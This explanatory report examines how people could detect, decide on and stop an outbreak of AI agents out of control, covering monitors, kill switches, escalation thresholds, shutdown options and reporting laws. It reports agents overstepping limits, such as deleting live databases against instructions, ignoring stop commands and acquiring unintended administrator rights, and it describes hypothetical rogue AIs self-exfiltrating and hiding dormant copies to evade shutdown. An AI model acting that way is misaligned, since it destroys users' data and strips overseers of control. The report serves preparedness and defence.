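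*Signals in the Noise* concludes that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. It rates the feasibility of detecting replication across infrastructure as low unless regulators give observers access to private data. It considers open sources more promising for cases that develop slowly inside institutions, but even then outsiders may see the damage and miss the cause. In December 2025, a coding agent told to fix a bug at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Customers noticed the outage at once, but it would have looked much the same to them if an engineer had caused it.

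When the study appeared on 23 June 2026, its researchers knew of no confirmed case on which to test their methods. The July attack would make a good first test, because investigators now know roughly when each public trace appeared. Analysts who have not studied the case could go through the traces in that order while others record how long they take to notice the attack.

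## Can people decide in time to stop it?

Once responders know that agents are out of control, somebody has to decide how much to switch off and whether stopping the agents is worth the disruption. People can probably decide within minutes if the stop is small and easy to reverse. A large stop is harder to order in time, because a single alarm rarely justifies it and most companies and governments haven't decided in advance what would justify one.

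### Why a correct alarm may not lead to a decision

Early signs of an outbreak will often have a plausible harmless explanation, as they probably did when OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking evaluation continue on 27 June 2026. A large transfer at night could be a backup, and an unfamiliar administrator account could belong to a new colleague. Waiting is right most of the time, and anyone who stops the agents has to justify the interruption the next morning.

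The person watching the monitor may also lack the authority to act. An engineer might be allowed to pause one run but need a director's approval to halt all training, and convincing the director takes time. When several governments are involved, it may not even be clear whom to convince. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and treats this as more an institutional problem than a technical one. The Future Society's *AI security policy* says the United States has no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

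Even someone with the authority to act needs a standard for using it. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks lacked clear thresholds for an emergency response and a consistent approach to escalation (passing a problem up to people with more authority).

In exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played a cabinet responding to a scenario in which criminals used a fictional AI model for large-scale cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Without clear triggers for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had a reason to hesitate, because the government in the scenario had publicly funded the model's developer. Acting against the company meant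 admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic consequences. Criminals were behind these attacks, so the exercises don't show how the same officials would respond to AI agents that nobody was directing, but similar reasons for delay would probably apply.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose a threshold for bringing in other countries. The full version, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), uses eight criteria to sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" or "discard". Three conditions each lead to immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, model weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the system. Once weights leave its control, a developer usually can't see what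 happens to them, so a rule that waits for confirmed harm would probably take effect too late.

People also have to recognize when an incident has crossed the threshold. Gomez and Machado cite a bad example from the EU's AI Act, where the test is whether an incident infringes obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Responders could hardly settle that during an emergency. But their own third condition has a milder form of the same problem. On 27 June OpenAI's agents held administrator rights that nobody had meant them to have, but staff could still have ended the evaluation, so sensible people might disagree about whether the developer had lost control. It would be easier to check whether an agent holds administrator rights that no person gave it.

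### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks, 10 of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The monitor would flag 9 dangerous tasks and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.09 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An engineer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every outbreak.

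The monitor is reasonably good. A run that sets off its alarm is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as a run chosen at random, but dangerous runs are extremely rare. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous run, an alarm would be correct only 0.1 per cent of the time. Reducing false alarms helps more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless runs instead of 1 per cent, an alarm would be correct about 0.9 per cent of the time.

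Checking flagged runs again with a different method helps most. If the second method has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous runs and only 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. The chance that a twice-flagged run is dangerous then rises to 7.5 per cent. If a third independent test also flags the run, the chance is 88 per cent.

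The tests take time, and each one misses some dangerous runs. Only 73 per cent of dangerous runs would fail all three tests, so a company that waited for all three alarms before acting would let more than a quarter of them continue. The tests may also not be independent, and a second monitor that uses the same AI model as the first might add little.

### When stopping pays

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *L* the loss that people avoid by acting now, and *C* the cost of stopping. On average, stopping prevents a loss of *p* × *L*, so it pays if

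*p* × *L* > *C*.

If ending a run and repeating it later costs $1,000, and the only evidence is one alarm from the invented monitor, stopping is worth the cost when *L* exceeds about $1.1 million. A company that stopped every flagged run would pay about $10 million for some 10,000 stops and catch nine dangerous runs, which works out to the same $1.1 million for each one caught.

The less a stop costs, the smaller the loss it must prevent to be justified. If the company can pause a run for $10 while someone looks at it, the pause has to prevent a loss of only about $11,000. At the other extreme is a hypothetical national shutdown of data centres that costs $10 billion. The table shows how large the avoided loss must be in each case.

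| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance that the danger is real | Loss that justifies a $1,000 stop | Loss that justifies a $10 billion stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.09% | $1.1 million | $11 trillion |
| Two independent alarms | 7.5% | $13,300 | $133 billion |
| Three independent alarms | 88% | $1,140 | $11.4 billion |

Nobody could reasonably order a national shutdown after one alarm. Three alarms might justify one, but the outbreak would have had more time to spread while people collected evidence. A company can avoid some of this delay by pausing the suspicious agents first and investigating afterwards, and it loses very little if the alarm is false.

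Small stops work best early in an outbreak. Once agents have spread to fifty data centres, pausing one centre still costs little but prevents much less harm. If responders put off a $1,000 stop, only a very expensive one may still help a few days later.

People may also disagree about whose losses count. The staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would have answered to OpenAI for an unnecessary stop, but the later attack did much of its damage at Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low and stop too late. Employees may also set *C* too high if they expect to be blamed for a false alarm but not for a delay that looks reasonable.

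The rule is less useful when *L* is enormous. If someone sets the loss from an AI catastrophe at a quadrillion dollars, a single alarm that is almost certainly false appears to justify spending $900 billion. *L* should include only the loss that this particular stop would prevent, which nobody can estimate with much confidence for an unprecedented disaster. A national shutdown could also kill people who depend on hospitals or emergency services, and that harm belongs in *C*.

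### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has rehearsed a decision of this size in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. In each run, 11 to 14 participants spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. Across the four runs, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other research organisations filled the rest.

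In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking control of factories.

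The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they quickly needed China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

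Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Suppose the officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that China is responsible, a 30 per cent chance that terrorists are and a 30 per cent chance that an AI is. Isolating a compromised data centre could help in all three cases, so they can order it before they know who did it. Mobilising against China helps only if China did it, and could make things much worse if an AI is to blame.

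A shutdown was more difficult. In all four runs, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of machines and infrastructure run by software. They would have preferred to switch off only the most dangerous systems, but they didn't know which those were or what to unplug first. They also couldn't estimate how the measures would affect society, so they knew neither *L* nor *C*. Uncertainty about further attacks still pushed them towards more aggressive steps, including disruptive ones. In two runs, they disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

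Above all, the participants asked for the ability to analyse AI systems and trace an attack quickly, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed plan, written before the crisis, for finding and shutting down compromised systems. Many thought that once agents had spread as far as they had in the second half, an effective response might be almost impossible.

An exercise like this can show which questions experienced people get stuck on, but not how likely such an outbreak is or how long a real decision would take. The organisers announced the culprit after one simulated week, whereas real investigators might still disagree by then. They also chose a very severe outbreak, which probably explains some of the participants' pessimism. Although everyone wanted faster attribution, the exercise didn't test whether it would have led to better decisions. Smith and colleagues suggest giving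 future participants faster attribution, which would be a useful test, especially if other groups played the same scenario without it.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have had to judge within minutes whether an alarm meant a real attack. Their experience is weaker evidence than it first appears for the two opposite lessons people draw from it. One is that nobody can decide well in so little time, and the other is that a human check prevents disaster.

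On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a computer test got into the live warning display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles. According to an account by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, relayed in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers at other command posts noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. The officers concluded in under six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president.

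On 3 June 1980 a computer at NORAD reported first 2 and then 200 missiles, apparently because of a faulty 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers then checked the sensors, found nothing unusual and called off the alert. The false warning recurred three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that staff handled the second warning at a lower level, although some bomber crews started their engines again.

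The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet early-warning system reported five missiles from the United States, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains. His instructions were to report the warning to his superiors. WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) recounts that he held it back and learned 23 minutes later that he had been right. He said in 2013 that he had never been sure at the time, according to Wikipedia's *Stanislav Petrov*.

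So people can make good decisions in minutes. But the officers could compare the alarm with other sensors, which worked like the second and third tests in the invented example, and they knew roughly what a real attack would look like. Someone reviewing AI agents, by contrast, may see only the monitor's summary, and nobody has much experience of an outbreak's first hour.

A reviewer who has nothing to compare a machine's report with may simply accept it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Petrov resisted it partly because his system was new and he doubted it. Too many false alarms can cause the opposite problem, where reviewers dismiss real ones. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the US State Department, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A reviewer who has seen a thousand false alarms from an AI monitor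 may be just as complacent about the next alarm.

These four alarms can't support as much confidence in human judgement as Brown had. He took the 1979 case as evidence that people can override computer mistakes. He repeated the point in 1980, when he warned President Carter to expect more false alerts but saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step because of one. Yet a check that failed one time in three would still have about a 20 per cent chance of working all four times. Other false alarms make the record somewhat better, but conditions could also have been worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. It is also unclear what Petrov's superiors would have done with his report.

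More importantly for AI outbreaks, all of these alarms were false, so the right decision was to hold back. Cases where people resisted a false alarm don't show that people will act on a true one, as OpenAI's staff needed to do on 27 June.

The consequences of a mistake are also very different. A nuclear missile can't be recalled after launch, whereas a paused agent can usually start again an hour later. A nuclear officer should therefore demand overwhelming evidence before launching. The same caution is right for a national shutdown, but responders who applied it to a pause would often wait too long. This is one reason to consider letting machines make the smallest stops automatically.

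### Fifteen minutes to choose

Experiments give a less favourable picture of decisions under time pressure. In late 2021, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tested a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit on students and Washington policy professionals, according to Princeton SGS, a university programme on science and global security. The participant plays a US president who has 15 minutes to respond to a missile warning. Most participants chose to escalate and felt pressed to decide while still uncertain, according to The Guardian's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Weiner and Kütt conclude in a Princeton SGS seminar announcement that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally in such a crisis.

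Time pressure may not fully explain why people choose to retaliate, since some would do so even if they had a week. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, described in Scientific American, participants read about an imaginary war with Iran and faced no incoming missiles. About 56 per cent still approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops, and about 48 per cent approved when the strike would kill two million.

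The options people are given also affect what they choose. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but that most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't, even if they feel deeply uneasy about it.

This might well apply to AI incidents, although nobody seems to have tested it. If on-call engineers' instructions mention only letting the agents continue or shutting down the whole cluster, many engineers will probably let them continue. Adding the option "pause these agents for an hour" might help more than giving engineers another hour to think.

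### When there are days

Responders to a slower outbreak have more time than the nuclear officers had. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes another false alarm, about a missile off the coast of Oregon, during which the White House aide William Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". With days to decide, responders can run a second test, call the company on the other end of the suspicious traffic, and ask a colleague to argue against the harmless explanation. They can also respond in steps, first pausing a few agents, then isolating a group of machines, and shutting down a data centre only if the evidence gets stronger.

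People who have days to respond can keep postponing the decision to stop an outbreak. Suppose a stop costs $10 million and there is a 10 per cent chance that the outbreak is real. A real outbreak will do $1 million of damage in the first 12 hours, and the damage will double in every 12 hours after that. Engineers promise a test that will settle the question in 12 hours. If the responders wait for it, they risk a 10 per cent chance of $1 million in damage, or $100,000 on average. They should clearly wait, because stopping now carries a 90 per cent chance of wasting $10 million, or $9 million on average.

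Suppose the test is inconclusive, and the engineers promise a better one in another 12 hours. The same calculation still favours waiting. If the responders believe the promise every time, they will wait seven times in a row, until hour 84. At that point, the average damage from waiting another 12 hours, $12.8 million, exceeds the $9 million for the first time. If the outbreak is real, it will already have done $127 million of damage.

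Responders go wrong when they keep believing that the next test will settle the matter. If no more evidence is coming, they must choose between stopping now and letting a possible outbreak run. A real outbreak would do more than $16 billion of damage in a week, so even a 10 per cent chance of one easily justifies a stop that costs $10 million. Responders who limited themselves to two tests before ordering the stop would act at hour 24, after at most $3 million of damage.

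They should set that limit when they first decide to wait, because each further delay will seem as reasonable as the last. OpenAI's new half-hour limit for ruling out a real problem works this way on a small scale. For a stop that costs millions, the limit might reasonably be a day, provided that someone with the authority to order the stop has agreed to the limit and will be awake when it expires.

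## How quickly can an outbreak be stopped once the decision is made?

How long it takes to stop an outbreak depends mostly on how far the agents have spread and who owns the machines they have reached. A developer can stop an agent on its own computers within seconds of deciding to. Finding every other version of the same model can take days, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026, and the developer may never be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's machine.

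### From one run to part of the internet

The table lists actions from narrowest to most drastic. Hardly anyone has timed these actions in a real outbreak, so the times are rough estimates. They assume that responders already know what to switch off and have permission to do it.

| Action | Who can do it | Time | What it disrupts | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a run | The developer or user | Seconds to minutes | Work in progress | Programs and accounts the agents set up elsewhere |
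| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Minutes to hours | People and services that share them | Stolen credentials nobody knows about |
| Isolate a network | Its owner | Minutes to hours | Everything that needs the connection | Agents that have already left |
| Lock down model weights | The developer | Hours to days | Research and products that use the model | Stolen copies and published weights |
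| Cut off cloud customers | The cloud provider | Minutes per account | Innocent customers whose accounts the agents took over | Other providers and private hardware |
| Power down a data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Every service hosted there | Copies elsewhere |
| Shut down part of the internet | Network operators, often on a government's order | Under an hour for some countries | Payments, hospitals, the responders' own communications | Copies that can run without a connection |

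If the model runs only on the developer's servers, switching it off there also stops agents that have broken into other companies' networks, because they depend on it for every step. But any scheduled programs or administrator accounts the agents created will keep working. OpenAI's second group of agents took over a server using material that the first group had left on it.

Before responders replace stolen credentials, they should isolate or rebuild any machine that agents still control. Otherwise, the agents may be able to read the new credentials as soon as they arrive. Isolating a machine can also lock out engineers who work remotely, and somebody may then have to drive to the data centre.

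Locking down weights protects only the copies that a developer still holds. If the developer has published the weights, a hosting site can delete its copy, but everyone who has downloaded the file keeps theirs. Somani and colleagues want governments to strengthen the protection of model weights, which helps only if it happens before a theft.

A cloud provider can suspend an account quickly, but if agents are hiding in a hospital's account, suspending it takes the hospital offline too. Agents with accounts at five providers could also move their work to the other four whenever one provider acts alone.

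Powering down a single data centre may not stop a model, because leading commercial models already run across several, as Vox points out. The operator also has to cooperate. If a government only orders the electricity company to cut the supply, batteries and diesel generators can often keep a data centre running for a day or more.

In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks dropped off the global internet within about half an hour. They returned five days later. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for nearly four more days than most of the others. A national shutdown like this would keep AI copies in the country from reaching foreign machines, but copies with their own hardware would keep running.

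An incomplete stop may only delay the outbreak. Suppose responders delete 99 per cent of the 1,600 copies in the invented outbreak that doubles every 12 hours. The remaining 16 would grow back to 1,600 in about 80 hours if nothing else slowed them down. The delay helps only if responders use it to find the remaining copies.

### When the stop command does not work

A kill switch is a mechanism, prepared in advance, that halts a system whatever the system is doing. A message telling an agent to stop is much weaker, because the agent has to read it and comply. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that started deleting the email of a director of alignment at Meta. She repeatedly messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then more than 200 emails were gone.

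The case is one of 695 that the researchers collected from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for the names of known agent products, cases the databases had tagged as "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then read the news reports behind each case and kept those in which a real system had failed in its dealings with people. In 42 cases, an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed. In 60, people could see the problem but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. A case could count towards both totals.

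We can't use these numbers to estimate how often stops fail, because stops that work rarely make the news and companies seldom publicise the failures they catch internally. The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests it missed about 230 in all.

Many of the cases also have little to do with outbreaks. In 25 of the 42 failed stops, people were closely involved in each action the system took. Some of these involved chatbots that kept making sexual advances after users told them to stop. The other 17 involved systems that worked more independently, such as an Australian telecoms company's bot that kept sending technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Of the 60 cases that left no time to intervene, 54 involved the more independent systems. That fits the idea that people lose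 their chance to intervene when an agent completes many steps between check-ins, though the independent systems also tended to be newer.

The clearest example of harm that nobody could have interrupted is the deletion of a database at the company PocketOS. A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine task on a test system. It used an access key that was issued for managing internet domains but also gave it control over the company's live data. According to Wang and colleagues, it deleted the live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds, which would barely have given a person time to read an alarm raised in the first second.

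The PocketOS agent didn't spread, so this was not an outbreak. But an outbreak that lasts two weeks may contain thousands of nine-second steps, and a kill switch can only prevent the steps that haven't happened yet. To guard against the first such deletion, a company has to limit the agent beforehand, for example by giving it a key that cannot delete anything or by keeping a backup that the key cannot reach.

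People in the study who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation with the AI. When an Amazon Alexa speaker played loud music at two in the morning in an empty German flat, the owner could not stop it from his phone, and the police had to go in and unplug it. Instructions typed beforehand are no more reliable. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. A kill switch should therefore act on the program, the network connection or the power supply, without relying on the agent to follow instructions.

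Some kill switches work even if nobody knows where the system is. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular authorisation, enforced by their hardware, from equipment under human control. If each authorisation lasted 24 hours, people could stop a lost robot within a day by not renewing its authorisation. The same method might work for AI chips, but only for those built with it. A fault in the authorisation service could also stop every machine that depends on it. Gruetzemacher accepts that kind of risk for circuit breakers, which he thinks should disconnect systems if the breaker itself fails.

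### Matching the response to the severity

Gruetzemacher's framework first distinguishes cases where regaining control would be impossible from those where it would be extremely costly. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and people can only work beforehand to prevent the situation. If it would be extremely costly, the plan depends on how severe the loss of control is and whether it is accidental or adversarial.

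For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset. Against an adversarial AI, he recommends escalation, in which people deliberately authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He sorts the measures into three classes.

| Class | When it applies | Against an adversarial AI | Against an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
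| 0 | People can contain the incident by disrupting one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval at set points |
| 1 | The incident justifies substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network segmentation |
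| 2 | The incident justifies widespread emergency shutdowns | Shutdown of power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

The July attack on Hugging Face would probably be Class 0, since the two companies contained it without restricting anyone else's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher's example of a damaging Class 0 incident, written two months earlier, is an agent that spreads malicious software from a data centre until people detect it and shut it down. He expects few incidents to fall just above this class, because an AI that has escaped one data centre has probably spread to many places. Responders may therefore have to go straight from restricting one site to restricting a large part of a country's infrastructure.

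The best time to act against a capable adversarial AI is just after it has escaped, while it still depends on a few machines that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this the self-exfiltration window. Once the AI has spare copies and is embedded in important systems, Class 1 measures may fail, because they work only if it needs infrastructure the authorities can control. A swarm of much weaker agents could also be hard to remove if it spread across enough household devices.

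He proposes using a class of measures when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the measures would do. This is a sensible way to keep the response proportionate, but it could be dangerously slow if officials counted only the damage already done. Suppose a shutdown would cost $10 billion and take 24 hours, and the outbreak's damage doubles every 12 hours. If officials wait until the damage reaches $10 billion, it will reach $40 billion by the time the shutdown takes effect. To limit the damage to $10 billion, they would have to order the shutdown at $2.5 billion.

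After containing an outbreak, responders must also keep it from restarting. An adversarial AI might leave dormant copies that start again when people restore power or network connections. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides parts of its weights on many household devices and waits for news that the emergency is over. The surest remedies are to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the affected equipment, but he doubts that people would do either unless the damage had been close to existential. After a drastic shutdown, leaders would face great pressure to reconnect everything long before anyone could be sure it was safe.

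Preparation can shorten that emergency and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. If a country can get food and medicine to people without digital networks, fewer people will die when it switches the networks off. Gruetzemacher considers such preparation politically easier than slowing AI development, and adds that credible containment might deter an AI from attempting a takeover.

The framework is still preliminary. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that he doesn't cover how to detect an incident or tell an accidental one from an adversarial one. The framework also gives no times for any of the measures. It would have helped the officials in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise decide how far to go, but not which systems to unplug first.

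### Weapons, blackouts and hunter AIs

The broadest measures are intended to reach an AI anywhere in the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The options it considers are an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

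The pulse would come from nuclear weapons detonated high above the Earth, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out to give the atmosphere time to recover between them.

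Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be as well shielded. The pulse could severely damage the electricity grid, which might cut off power to the AI but would also cut it off to hospitals and the people trying to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power to particular data centres would probably be better where responders can identify them.

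A global internet shutdown could keep an AI's copies from spreading and coordinating, though it would not destroy the AI. The internet has no central switch. The largest network companies could stop directing traffic, but the United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably outside the country. Another option would be to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep their own records, so most names would still work for up to a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

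People could also disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest could disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help. All of these methods would disrupt banking, public safety and other essential services, and responders would have to find the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate.

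The AI tools are the most speculative option. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread through the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to find hardware where it could. But a tightly controlled hunter might be too limited to win, and loosening the controls could let it become a second outbreak. Vermeer still thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options.

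He suggests combining the measures, but some of them would interfere with each other. A hunter that travels over the internet cannot reach machines that a shutdown has cut off, so people would have to release it before the shutdown, while the AI could still spread. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, since they don't immediately cut the AI off from power or networks. In that case, people would have to install the hunter on each isolated network or carefully reconnect the networks one by one.

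The two researchers' views are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and builds on it. Vermeer's pessimism applies to the hardest case. An outbreak that had reached only three data centres would be far easier to stop. He deliberately left out local measures and those needing lengthy coordination with other countries, and he thinks planning that coordination before a crisis could make better options available.

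### After the cause is gone

People may stop the cause of a disaster quickly and still spend days repairing its effects. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft.

Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, so the speed of the decision mattered. But many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download a correction. Staff often had to go to each one, restart it in a special mode and delete the faulty file, and many also needed a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike's chief executive announced on 25 July that more than 97 per cent of the company's Windows sensors were back online, a recovery that had taken more than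 a hundred times as long as withdrawing the update.

Repairs after an AI outbreak could be harder than those after the CrowdStrike outage, when the company knew which file was at fault and the file could be deleted without resistance. Responders might have to check millions of machines for changes that differ from one machine to the next. If the machines were still running, though, they could do much of this work remotely.

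Some effects can also continue after the computers are repaired. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its disruption lasted well after other airlines had largely recovered, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes. Its planes and crews were in the wrong places and still had to be moved after the computers were restarted.

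## Can companies and governments coordinate within days?

Once agents have reached other organisations' machines, their developer needs help from people it has no authority over. Companies can arrange that help within days if they already know each other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026. Governments are less ready. As of December 2026, many legal deadlines for reporting an AI incident are too long for an outbreak that lasts a week. The US government is still working out what companies should report, and the planned warning channel between the United States and China does not seem to have opened.

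### The path of a warning

Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have broken into 300 companies. If each phone call takes 20 minutes, one employee needs 100 hours to warn them all, and ten employees need ten hours. That is fast enough for most outbreaks lasting a week, provided the developer knows which companies to call. But the people who answer may not believe the warning, because a stranger who reports a break-in and asks for an urgent password change sounds like a fraudster, and agents could make such calls too. The recipient has to check that the call is real, which takes longer if the two companies have never exchanged contacts.

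Cloud providers can see which machines are busy and suspend the accounts in which copies are running, but to find those accounts they need the developer's knowledge of how its agents behave. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests that authorities and computing providers watch together for signs of replication. A provider will want evidence before it cuts off a paying customer, but the developer may hesitate to hand over logs that contain stolen passwords or details of an unreleased model. Six large companies, including the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have agreed to share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A small hosting company with a few hundred GPUs would probably hear about an outbreak only if someone thought to contact it.

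In the United States, much of what a developer tells the federal government about an outbreak is voluntary. In practices published on 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to report control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA. Any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA still applies. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) points out that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. One outbreak can be both, so the victim might report a break-in to one office while the developer reports a misbehaving agent to another. Somebody would then have to notice that the two reports concern the same event.

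Foreign governments are likely to hear about an outbreak last, either from the developer or through the developer's government. Each extra step delays the warning. If it waits 12 hours in each of four offices, an outbreak that doubles every 12 hours will be 16 times as large when the warning arrives.

### Legal deadlines and a week-long outbreak

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models all set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. The EU code is voluntary, but as Zhang and colleagues explain, companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that don't sign the code must show compliance in another way.

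The table applies the deadlines to the invented outbreak that starts with 100 copies, doubles every 12 hours and has 20,000 usable machines within reach. It assumes that the developer notices the outbreak after two days, when there are about 1,490 copies, and immediately recognises a duty to report it.

| Rule | Deadline, and what starts it | Recipient | Status in December 2026 | Latest report, counted from the start of the outbreak |
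|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to life | 24 hours after the developer discovers the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police | In force | 3 days, about 4,900 copies |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the developer learns that its model is involved | The EU's AI Office | In use, voluntary | 4 days, about 11,300 copies |
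| RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | An office in New York's financial regulator | In force from 1 January 2027 | 5 days, about 16,700 copies |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer learns that its model is involved | The EU's AI Office | In use, voluntary | 7 days, about 19,800 copies |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force | 17 days, long after growth has stopped |

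If a company used all the time the EU code allows for reporting a cybersecurity breach, the outbreak would have taken over nearly every machine it could by the time the company reported it. A sensible developer would report before the deadline.

The deadlines also start late. In July, OpenAI learned that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in only eight to nine days after they ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. A five-day deadline starting then would have expired about two weeks after the break-in.

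California's 24-hour rule is fast enough to help, but it covers few cases. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could have argued for days about whether it had to be reported to California.

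The AI Act has a separate reporting system for AI in high-risk uses, but the EU has postponed the rules for those uses until at least December 2027.

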